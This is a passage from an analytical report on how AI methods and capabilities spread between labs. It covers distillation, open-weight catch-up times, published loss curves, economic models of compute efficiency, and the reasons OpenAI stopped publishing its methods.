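Later reports from DeepSeek follow the same pattern, with more emphasis on agents. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, the company described the changes that kept GRPO stable in much larger runs. It said it had spent more than 10% as much computation on post-training as on pretraining, and had built over 1,800 simulated environments to train the model to use tools. It described in general terms how it built the environments but did not publish them. In 2026, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI continued to describe their algorithms openly. DeepSeek, for example, described its use of Muon in V4.

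MiniMax and Zhipu AI disclosed their spending on research computing in January 2026 because they were about to sell shares to the public. A company that can copy others' methods should need fewer experiments, and so should spend a larger share of its research computation on final training runs. Epoch AI found that MiniMax did spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI, but Zhipu AI did not. Epoch called the evidence inconclusive because there were only three companies to compare.

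R1 also affected what other Chinese companies released. Baidu, which had favoured closed models, cited DeepSeek when it opened the weights of ERNIE 4.5. Alibaba still keeps its best models closed while opening most of the others.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) measured how long the best open-weight models took to match the benchmark scores of the first closed model of each new kind. An updated R1 matched the o1 preview after 8.5 months. Among models built to work as agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after 6 months. Anthropic and OpenAI had not published their recipes.

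The followers therefore caught up faster with agents, although no one had published a recipe for matching Opus 4.5 as DeepSeek did for o1. Their published reports probably helped, since each could build on the others' methods, but training on the outputs of the American models may also have helped. Benchmarks also overstate the followers' progress. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Anthropic's Fable 5 for daily work, even though Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. They also estimate that Anthropic released Mythos about 114 days after training it, a delay that these catch-up times leave out.

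## Does publishing a method advance the frontier as much as releasing a model?

Chinese developers matched American agents within about half a year, although Anthropic and OpenAI had not published how they built theirs. Both companies were selling their models, so anyone could still study how the models behaved, though rivals would have learned different things from a paper.

A developer can sell access to a model and keep everything else private, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or it can publish the weights, a method, or just a finding such as a test score. The table compares what a rival gets from each one alone, though developers often combine them.

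| What a rival gets | Paid access | Open weights | Method paper | Bare finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that it can be done | Strong, because customers can test the model | Strong | Moderate until someone reproduces the result | Weak, because it rests on the developer's word |
| Outputs to train on | Yes, within the seller's limits | Yes, without limit | A few examples | None |
| Internal details | Guesses at size, from speed and price | Full architecture and parameters, but not the data or training settings | Whatever the researchers describe | None |
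| Technique | Guesswork | Partial | Yes | At most a hint of where to look |
| Commercial pressure | Strong | Strong, especially on prices | Weak | Weak, unless investors react |

Companies lose customers to better products, not to better papers. By Hao's account, ChatGPT moved Google's leaders as years of papers had not.

A released model also benefits from work that papers tend to leave out, chiefly the choice of training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports that, in the small-scale experiment mentioned earlier, better public text collections cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, while better model recipes cut it 3.7-fold. If the split is similar at full scale, a rival that reads a paper on architecture gets the smaller reduction, while one that trains on a good model's answers gets some of the benefit of both.

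### How other developers came to have a GPT-3

In 2022 Ben Cottier, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, studied how models like GPT-3 spread. He counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was a dense network trained with at least 10²³ operations to predict text, about a third of GPT-3's total. He built a database of such models, questioned people who had worked on large language models, and studied nine cases closely, including two attempts that fell short. He gave his conclusions as best guesses with 90% confidence ranges.

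OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights, so developers that wanted the weights of such a model had to train one until May 2022, when Meta offered researchers OPT-175B, its copy of GPT-3. Most developers changed GPT-3's design instead of copying it. Cottier found no case of theft or leaking.

He ranked computation as the main obstacle. A GPT-3-like model took roughly $1 million to $10 million of computation, which he estimated was 87% (range 64% to 98%) of the combined cost of computing and salaries. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, tried to copy GPT-3 but could not get enough chips. He ranked expertise second, especially the engineering needed to train one model across many chips. With one possible exception, only teams of ten or more had built such a model.

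Missing ideas were a smaller obstacle, because nobody had to find a major new algorithm once the GPT-3 paper was out. The ideas were easy to get partly because OpenAI had published them. Cottier guessed that without the GPT-3 and scaling-law papers, another developer would have needed about six more months to get there, with a range of 1 to 18 months.

Cottier used the term "diffusion cascade" for the way the remaining gaps closed. Developers published parts of what was needed to build a model like GPT-3: software, datasets, smaller models and scattered details of how they had trained larger ones. Together, these made such a model much easier to build. Cottier thought the software mattered most. In 2019 Nvidia released Megatron-LM, the code behind its own 8-billion-parameter model, but not the trained model. Developers later built OPT-175B, Jurassic-1 and BLOOM partly on that code. EleutherAI's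 public text collection, the Pile, supplied part of OPT-175B's training data.

Cottier also estimated how much time particular pieces of information saved, or would have saved.

| Information | Who gained | Best guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existence of GPT-3 | DeepMind and Google | 6 months | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | EleutherAI | 2 months | 1 to 6 months |
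| GPT-3's training code, if OpenAI had published it | Meta | 2 weeks | 1 to 6 weeks |
| A large enough dataset and the code to prepare it, if available | EleutherAI | 4 weeks | 1 to 10 weeks |
| GPT-3's settings, which OpenAI did publish | EleutherAI | 2 weeks | 0 to 6 weeks |

These estimates are one person's judgements, and the ranges are wide. Still, the largest is for learning that GPT-3 existed, and it applies to the two developers with the most chips. The details saved weeks, mostly for a small team. Cottier put the value of a full set of published settings at 8% of the computing bill (range 1% to 20%), because a developer that has them can skip many trial runs.

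He could not tell how much of the six months came from the paper, the publicity, or talk between insiders. Geoffrey Irving told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" for DeepMind to build Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter model. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive as engineering but not surprising.

Access to GPT-3 seems to have drawn more public attention than the paper did. OpenAI published the paper in late May 2020 without its usual blog post, and for six weeks Google searches for the model stayed at 1% to 2% of their later peak. Searches rose sharply in mid-July, when people with early access to OpenAI's paid service began posting demonstrations on Twitter, including working computer code. Search traffic measures the public's interest, though, and DeepMind's researchers could find the paper without this publicity.

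Cottier was sceptical that open weights had moved the frontier. He guessed that OPT-175B and BLOOM would speed up progress on applications by about half a month, because many more people could adapt and try them. He doubted that they would help anyone train a more advanced model. They arrived two years after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind already had better models, and he thought that even if they had been released earlier, developers would still have been short of chips and engineers.

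Cottier's view of what followers gain from weights now looks too pessimistic. Open-weight models now trail the best closed models by months instead of years, and post-training matters far more than it did in 2022, so downloading a base model can save a developer the most expensive step. ByteDance and Tsinghua developed DAPO using one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Nvidia built its reasoning models on Meta's Llama. But both teams worked with models weaker than the best closed ones, which supports Cottier's view of the frontier.

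### Training on a stronger model's answers

Rivals can also use a released model as a teacher. In distillation's strict form, a student model learns to match every probability that the teacher assigns to the next token. Its loss at each position is

−Σ p(x) ln q(x)

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Anyone with the teacher's weights can calculate p. A paying customer usually sees only the text, which means one token drawn at random according to p. Training on that token gives a loss of −ln q(x), and its average over many draws equals the full sum. The customer's student therefore gets the same lesson on average but needs more text to learn it. What companies now call distillation is mostly this cruder version.

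DeepSeek distilled R1 into several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Epoch AI compared the results on AIME, the high-school contest used earlier to compare R1 and o1; MATH, a set of competition problems; and GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
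| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did only about nine points better than guessing on GPQA, a four-option multiple-choice test. This fits Epoch AI's remark that OpenAI's small "mini" models often do worse on tests that require recalling a lot of knowledge. A small network can learn a way of solving problems more easily than it can store facts.

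The 32-billion-parameter student also allows a rare comparison between training on a model's answers and applying its training method directly. The student, trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6% on AIME. A Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47%. At that size, training on R1's answers worked much better, but R1 existed only because DeepSeek had applied the reinforcement learning method to a much larger base model.

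Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computation needed on a broad range of tasks severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It found that distilled students matched models with several times as much pretraining on GPQA, while on MATH the saving was several orders of magnitude. Epoch distrusted both figures because they were so far apart, and looked for evidence across broader sets of tests. Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Epoch treats that sixfold saving as an upper bound because distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's recipe. People comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, or roughly 42 Elo points, though the mini model probably has several times fewer parameters.

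Distillation can work with relatively few answers from the teacher. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, 0.03% of the number DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens this way, which Nathan Lambert thought could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. Anthropic has an interest in the matter as a competitor, and even if its accusation is entirely correct, that would not establish how much better the three companies' models became. Lambert also notes that a developer whose model must reason in many different environments still needs to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

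Distillation doesn't require the teacher's maker to publish a paper, but it does require a model that rivals can use. A company can therefore limit distillation by reserving its strongest model for itself or selected customers. Even when a rival has access, distillation gives the student no direct way to surpass its teacher.

Gains from a method paper last longer than gains from distilling a model. In the earlier example, a leader has 800 units of effective compute and a rival has 200. If the rival distils the leader's model and saves a factor of three, its next model performs as if trained with 600 units. A published method that doubles efficiency takes the rival only to 400. But the method keeps working when the rival buys more chips, and the rival can combine it with its own ideas and go beyond 800. If the rival distils instead, its own training methods still give it only 200 units, and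 it needs a new teacher for each generation.

### What could a rival learn from OpenAI's loss curve?

In November 2026, OpenAI published a finding without a method when it disclosed its pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. OpenAI measured it on held-out code from its own codebase. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token.

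A rival can learn the pace of progress from these figures. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to 13 models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. METR has since estimated that the second rate is four to ten times the first, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

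The rival can also project the curve. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A lab at 0.76 would need 2.7 years to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one.

The rival also learns that pretraining is still worth the money. OpenAI's base models had barely improved in the years before, and a competitor might have concluded that the money was better spent on reinforcement learning. Raschka had argued for a year that pretraining could still improve models, and he welcomed the curve as rare confirmation from a closed lab.

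But the curve does not reveal how OpenAI did it, or what it cost. Raschka wanted the same chart with training computation on the horizontal axis. To see why this matters, suppose that OpenAI's 2020 law held for these models, with loss falling as the 0.05 power of computation. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would then take

(0.91 / 0.76)²⁰ ≈ 37

times as much effective compute. OpenAI could have used 37 times as many operations, or six times as many with methods about six times as efficient, and the points on the chart would be the same. The old law came from much smaller models and a different kind of text, so the 37 is only an illustration. A rival choosing between buying chips and hiring researchers would want to know the real split.

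The rival can't place its own model on the chart. It does not have OpenAI's codebase to test on, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word. Two models that each give a word a probability of 0.4 predict it equally well, but their losses per token can differ. If the word is one token, the loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. If it is two tokens, the same loss is spread over both and averages 0.46.

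Some of what the curve did reveal was already known. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer gw argues that METR should have started from a mundane explanation. Industry watchers widely believed that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research paying off at once. gw's explanation is that OpenAI fixed its problems, then applied the ordinary improvements it had saved up and used computing power that was already available, so the loss fell steeply for a while. gw does not claim to be certain of this. If it is right, a well-informed rival gained little beyond confirmation and exact numbers.

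Loss also does not fully measure the capability of the products a rival has to beat. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indices show no break in early 2026 like the one in the loss. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, which the loss does not measure. OpenAI has admitted that its held-out sample was small. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement, although Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this explanation.

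The clearest effect of OpenAI's post on a competitor so far has been another disclosure. Twelve days later, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve, saying he was "responding in kind". METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. The two companies measured loss on different text, so comparing the curves doesn't show which company is ahead. Readers of both can now guess that whatever sped up pretraining in 2026 was not unique to OpenAI.

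### Which act moves which frontier?

A developer that wants to catch up usually gains more, and sooner, from a released model than from a method paper. The Qwen comparison and the speed with which Chinese companies matched American agents both suggest this. A finding on its own helps least, unless it persuades a developer to try something it had dismissed. Nobody has tested this fairly by giving one team only a paper and a similar team only access to a model. DeepSeek's comparison comes closest, but its student models learned from R1's complete reasoning, whereas OpenAI hides o1's complete reasoning from customers.

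A model release advances the public frontier as soon as the model is the best one available. A published method advances it only after someone has learned the method and trained a model with it. Over several years, the method may matter more, as the transformer did, because every later release can use it. Outsiders can't tell how much credit for current products belongs to published methods, because closed labs don't list the ones they use.

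Papers advance the private frontier more than model releases do, because a reader can take a method further than its writer did, while a downloaded or distilled model rarely gives the leading developer anything it lacks. Releases advance it indirectly, by prompting others to spend more and work more urgently.

That route may have a substantial effect. By the earlier formula, Cottier's estimate of six months for DeepMind and Google equals a compute multiplier of about 3.2 at tenfold annual growth, more than Muon's 1.9. However, his range of 1 to 18 months gives multipliers from 1.2 to 32, and he could not separate the effect of GPT-3's paper from that of its publicity. GPT-3 also encouraged DeepMind to build Gopher, and DeepMind discovered the corrected scaling rule in the work that followed. To compare the two routes properly, researchers would need to know which outside methods the leading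 labs have adopted and how their budgets changed after a competitor's launch, but none of those labs has published either.

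## Do published methods help the leading labs or the lagging ones more?

The leading labs don't list the outside methods they use, so researchers have looked for indirect evidence of who gains most from published work. They have built simple economic models, run regressions on data from hundreds of language models and trained small networks. Their answers depend on what counts as help, because a method can put a new ability within a lagging lab's reach without narrowing its gap with the leader.

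### The access effect and the performance effect

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps developers with the biggest budgets. Better chips and better methods both have these effects.

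Suppose three developers train with 100, 10 and 1 units of computation and never buy more chips. A new ability needs 300 units with today's methods, and published research triples everyone's efficiency each year.

| Developer's computation | Effective compute after one year | Gains the ability after | Leader's effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units | 300 | 1.0 year | 300 |
| 10 units | 30 | 3.1 years | 3,000 |
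| 1 unit | 3 | 5.2 years | 30,000 |

All three developers get the ability in the end, but the leader stays ten times ahead of the middle developer throughout. If R is the ratio between two developers' computation and g is the yearly growth rate of shared efficiency in natural logarithms, the smaller one follows after

lag = ln(R) / g

If the ratio between leader and laggard is tenfold and efficiency triples each year, the laggard is ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years, behind. If published methods raised efficiency tenfold a year, the lag would be one year. Faster publication therefore shortens the lag even if the ratio stays the same. If the leaders stop publishing, efficiency grows more slowly for everyone who relies on public methods, and the lag lengthens.

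The gap in results can also shrink while the ratio of computation stays fixed, because extra computation brings diminishing returns. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^−0.1. If the laggard's removable loss is 1.00, a leader with ten times the computation has 0.79. After both become a hundred times more efficient, the laggard has 0.63 and the leader 0.50, so the difference drops from 0.21 to 0.13. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes low-budget "meek" models that catch up in the long run as long as some progress remains shared, though more slowly if leaders keep their best methods private. However, a small difference in loss can go with a large difference in ability, as OpenAI's loss figures for 2026 suggest.

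Laggards can catch up completely on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, where classifiers passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving the leaders almost no room to improve. But in direct contests such as trading or litigation, even a slight lead can be worth a great deal.

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone gets each improvement, then drop that assumption. A leading lab can use every published method as well as its own secret ones, while a lagging lab has only the published ones until someone leaks a secret, changes jobs or makes the same discovery.

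### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate computation from shared and private know-how. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

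Here y is the score corrected for guessing, C is the training computation from the 6ND rule, and the left side is the log-odds of the score. The period term is what all developers gained over time, the developer term is a company's own advantage, and the model term is whatever remains.

They estimated β at 0.79, so ten times the computation would lift a score of 50% to about 69%. The period term rose by 0.69 between the earliest models and the latest. As a compute multiplier, that is

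M = 10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5

Matching a late-2024 score in early 2023 would have taken about 7.5 times as much computation. The table breaks down two changes in the log-odds: the rise in the best score and the shrinking of the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15%.

| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest capable model: Flan UL2 (16.6%) to Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
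|---|---|---|
| Computation | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own advantage | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Other features of the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total, allowing for rounding | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to computation. Developers behind the frontier reached the same score with 50 times less computation, and shared progress accounted for about half of what compensated for the reduction. If small developers are included, the reduction is close to 8,000-fold.

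The frontier result is less certain than it looks. The best early model in the data is Llama 2 70B, from July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, 26 times as many as Llama 2 70B. The comparison therefore mixes growth over time with the difference between a smaller developer's run and a larger one's. Mertens and colleagues also relied on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4. If that estimate is too high, the regression attributes too much of the progress to computation. The overestimate could also explain why GPT-4.5 looks so inefficient in the table.

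The study also relies mainly on one exam, although repeating the analysis with a mathematics test gave similar results, with a shared gain of 11-fold. Its main analysis leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data did not cover the computation they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added these models, computation still mattered most at the frontier, but by a smaller margin. The 7.5-fold gain cannot be credited entirely to publications, because developers also learn from one another's products and staff.

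The equation also gives every model from the same period the same bonus, whatever its size. Shared progress therefore adds 0.7 in both columns, and the main regression can't show who gained more. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation separately to the larger and smaller models of the major developers, with 61 in each group. By the formula for M, shared progress was worth about 51-fold for the larger models and 1.7-fold for the smaller ones. The samples are small, the gain for smaller models is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and errors in the estimated computation of closed models could inflate the 51. Still, the difference suggests that larger runs benefited more from shared knowledge.

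### Methods that pay more in big runs

A method is neutral between developers if it multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor. Others save proportionally more as the run gets bigger. Measured in units of the old method, the new method's effective compute can be written as

E(C) = kC^p

Suppose a method makes C units of compute as effective as kC^p units were before. If p is 1, the method multiplies every lab's effective compute by k, and a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. If p is 1.3, the same gap becomes 10^1.3 ≈ 20-fold. The value 1.3 is made up for illustration, but Gundlach and colleagues found this kind of difference between the transformer and the older LSTM.

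One estimate is that switching from the LSTM to the transformer cut the computation needed for training 352-fold at a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which was typical for a notable model in 2023. At that budget, the combined saving from all the advances reviewed up to 2023 was 3,360-fold. In runs of 10¹⁶ operations, it could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain in computing power that Moore's law gives in a decade. A developer with a tiny budget may therefore have gained less from ten years of research on algorithms than from cheaper chips. These figures are extrapolated from very small models, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the difference.

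Most later improvements seem to help leading and lagging labs about equally. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four post-2017 changes from a transformer, including its newer activation function and normalisation method, the scaling curve kept almost the same slope. The gains also overlapped. The improvements they tested, including the move from the LSTM, would have cut compute 21.7-fold if each had worked independently, but together they cut it only 7.9-fold. A lagging lab that adopts ten published tweaks should therefore expect a much smaller gain than it would get by multiplying the gains reported in the ten papers.

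In *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Sanderson, Foley and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models with and without particular methods. The table shows each method's compute multiplier. A multiplier below 1 means the method wasted computation.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention, which saves memory when a model answers | 0.67 | 0.93 |
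| Sparse attention, which skips some links between words | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation, which keeps the network's values in a steady range | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings, which encode word order | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Both attention methods hurt the smaller model and barely hurt the larger one. Sanderson and colleagues expected this, since the methods mainly help with long texts and big models, but they could not do runs large enough to show a gain. They also report a lower loss for sparse attention than for the baseline in the larger model, which does not fit the 0.96.

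Sanderson and colleagues describe layer normalisation and rotary embeddings as methods that help at any scale, but in their runs these helped the smaller model more. The combined gain fell from 3.5-fold to 1.8-fold as the model doubled in size. They stopped every run after 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size model needs, so the gains may partly reflect a faster start. FlashAttention, which anyone with a modern chip can use, barely changes the number of operations, but it uses the chip's memory better and cut the larger model's training from 484 minutes to 320.

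Better data probably also helps small runs most, because a small network has little capacity and needs carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb almost anything useful. Patel and Han doubt that better data matters as much in large models as in the small ones of their Dwarkesh Podcast experiment, though they think new model designs were valuable mainly because they stopped big runs from breaking down. Laggards would therefore gain a lot from published data recipes, which developers rarely release. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the full data recipe that a standard definition of open-source AI requires.

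This pattern may not be permanent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to big training runs because their runs kept getting bigger. If chips became scarce, they might look harder for methods that work with few.

The gap in training scale is also wider between universities and companies than between Chinese and American companies. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, more than 400 times the compute budget at which Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 352-fold saving from the transformer. A lab with much less compute than OpenAI can still do training runs large enough to use nearly every published method.

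### Spillovers run both ways

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. In April 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI doubted that labs with a tenth of the leaders' computation could make up the difference by copying, mainly because the leaders copy too. They read the laggards' papers and hire researchers from universities and smaller firms. After adjusting for prices, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek.

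Ho considered whether scarcity might make labs with less compute more inventive. They have more reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of computation, because leaders lose far more when a huge training run fails. But leaders can run more experiments, and Ho points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google.

Ho cites a study of spillovers between firms in other industries, which found that a firm's market value rose by 2% to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raised their research spending by 10%. He acknowledges that the figure is not directly comparable, but doubts that effects of this size could offset a tenfold gap.

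Ho's argument is strong on whether laggards can overtake the leaders, but weaker on whether publication helps both sides equally. Laggards can learn a lot when a leader publishes, but the leader may already know the methods that laggards publish. Publication could therefore help laggards more, though the gain is too small to close the gap.

AI agents may shift the advantage back toward leading labs. Ho expects these labs to run more copies of better models on their own research, which could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in chips stayed the same. They could also test published ideas faster than small labs could.

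### The case for the laggards

Published ideas have sometimes helped a lab with less compute more than one with more. Sanderson and colleagues compare DeepSeek's V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million on more powerful chips and performed no better. V3 uses a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each word. The idea dates from 1991, and researchers had published versions for large language models well before either company trained its model. Meta could read the same papers but used a conventional dense network. Mixture of experts explains only part of the 11-fold difference in chip-hours, because V3 had other improvements too.

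The lagging labs that release their weights are the easiest to track, and in 2026 they have not been far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days since a closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024 and R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so the lag has varied without a clear trend.

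Epoch AI estimates that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, counting an open model as level with a closed one if the difference could be chance. A stricter test gives a lag of six months. The comparable average for 2023 to October 2025 was three months, so the gap may have widened a little. Mozilla estimated a similar lag of 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. It also found that this length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would overtake closed ones in under a year, but the other measures give little reason to expect that.

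Open models lag further behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. Cybersecurity results are mixed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 465* that the UK AI Security Institute put two Chinese models 4 to 7 months behind on narrow hacking tasks, compared with a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The gap was larger on long, multi-step operations. By October 2026, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, had found a lag near the top of the 4-to-7-month range for Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

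These lags are short for labs with so much less computation. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5 at 148 and GPT-5, released 173 days earlier, at 150, a difference well within the margin of error. It estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5, about 11 times as many as Moonshot used, though it calls that figure speculative. Catch-up progress at the pace MIRI estimated, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, would account for a factor of four to seven over 173 days. The rest could come from Moonshot's own methods, training on stronger models' answers, tuning for public tests or an error in the GPT-5 estimate. These figures don't measure how much of the catching up came from papers.

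The access effect also extends to smaller models and developers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier models of a year or less earlier. Developers without research budgets have the most to gain from publications, because they could not have paid for the experiments. A start-up that can't afford to compare optimisers, for example, might never find the best one alone.

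### Which developers gain from which methods

How much a published method helps a developer depends as much on the kind of method as on the developer's size. The table is for papers clear enough for each reader to use.

| Published method | Leading lab | Compute-poor lab near the frontier | University or small company |
|---|---|---|---|
| One the leading labs already use | Nothing | The full multiplier | The full multiplier, if it works in small runs |
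| A new one that works equally well at any scale | The same multiplier on the largest base | The same multiplier | The same multiplier, and the longest wait avoided |
| A new one that pays more in big runs | The largest gain | A large gain | Little, and possibly a loss |
| Better data filtering | A smaller gain, if very large models need it less | A moderate gain | Probably the largest gain |

Lagging labs gain most when a leading lab publishes methods it already uses. Published methods also help lagging labs reach abilities that the leaders have had for some time. Leading labs gain most from an outsider's discovery that works well in large training runs.

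A lab with little compute can lose ground to the leader by publishing its own discovery. Suppose it has 10 units of effective compute against the leader's 100 and finds a method that doubles efficiency. While the method stays private, the lab has 20 units and the gap is fivefold. If it publishes and the leader adopts the method, the leader gains 100 units to the lab's 10, and the gap returns to tenfold.

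Published methods can help labs that have more chips than the researchers who developed them. Meta, which had far more chips than Stanford's researchers, used their direct preference optimisation to train Llama 3. The closed American labs may have benefited from DeepSeek's GRPO in a similar way, but they have not said whether they use it.

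## Why did the leading labs stop publishing their methods, and how well does secrecy hold?

The leading closed labs no longer describe how they train their models, so outsiders can't tell which published methods they use. As late as 2022, developers of models like GPT-3 still published nearly all their algorithmic details and settings. Google and OpenAI stopped within weeks of each other in early 2023, though OpenAI had given notice five years earlier.

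### OpenAI, from the Charter to GPT-4

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to "freely collaborate" with others. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future. It also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to be effective. That need also gave it a competitive reason for secrecy, although the Charter mentions only safety and security as reasons to publish less. The table shows what OpenAI disclosed about three later models.

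| Model | Method | Weights | Reasons OpenAI gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | A paper, without the training code or dataset | A small version at first, the full model nine months later | Misuse |
| GPT-3, mid-2020 | A paper with the main settings | Private, with access for approved customers | Income, the difficulty of running the model, misuse |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Almost nothing | Private, with access for customers | Competition and safety |

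OpenAI withheld GPT-2's files because it feared that people would use the model to fake news stories, impersonate others and automate spam. It explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that some researchers could reproduce the model, but that it wanted to give everyone else more time to discuss the consequences. It left the ideas behind GPT-2 public, arguing that nobody could control research in this area "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

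A year later, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of releasing it. The income would pay for research, most small firms could not have run such a large model, and OpenAI could cut off customers who misused it. Readers of the GPT-3 paper still learned enough to begin building their own versions.

With GPT-4, OpenAI withheld technical details from its paper as well. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* omits the model's size, hardware, training computation, dataset make-up and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Its scaling-law chart gives computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can see the shape of the curve but not how much computation OpenAI used.

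Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research* that the company had stopped publishing its methods mainly because many companies wanted to build the same thing. He said of its earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong." Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he expected that to change as models became more dangerous.

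### Google and Meta

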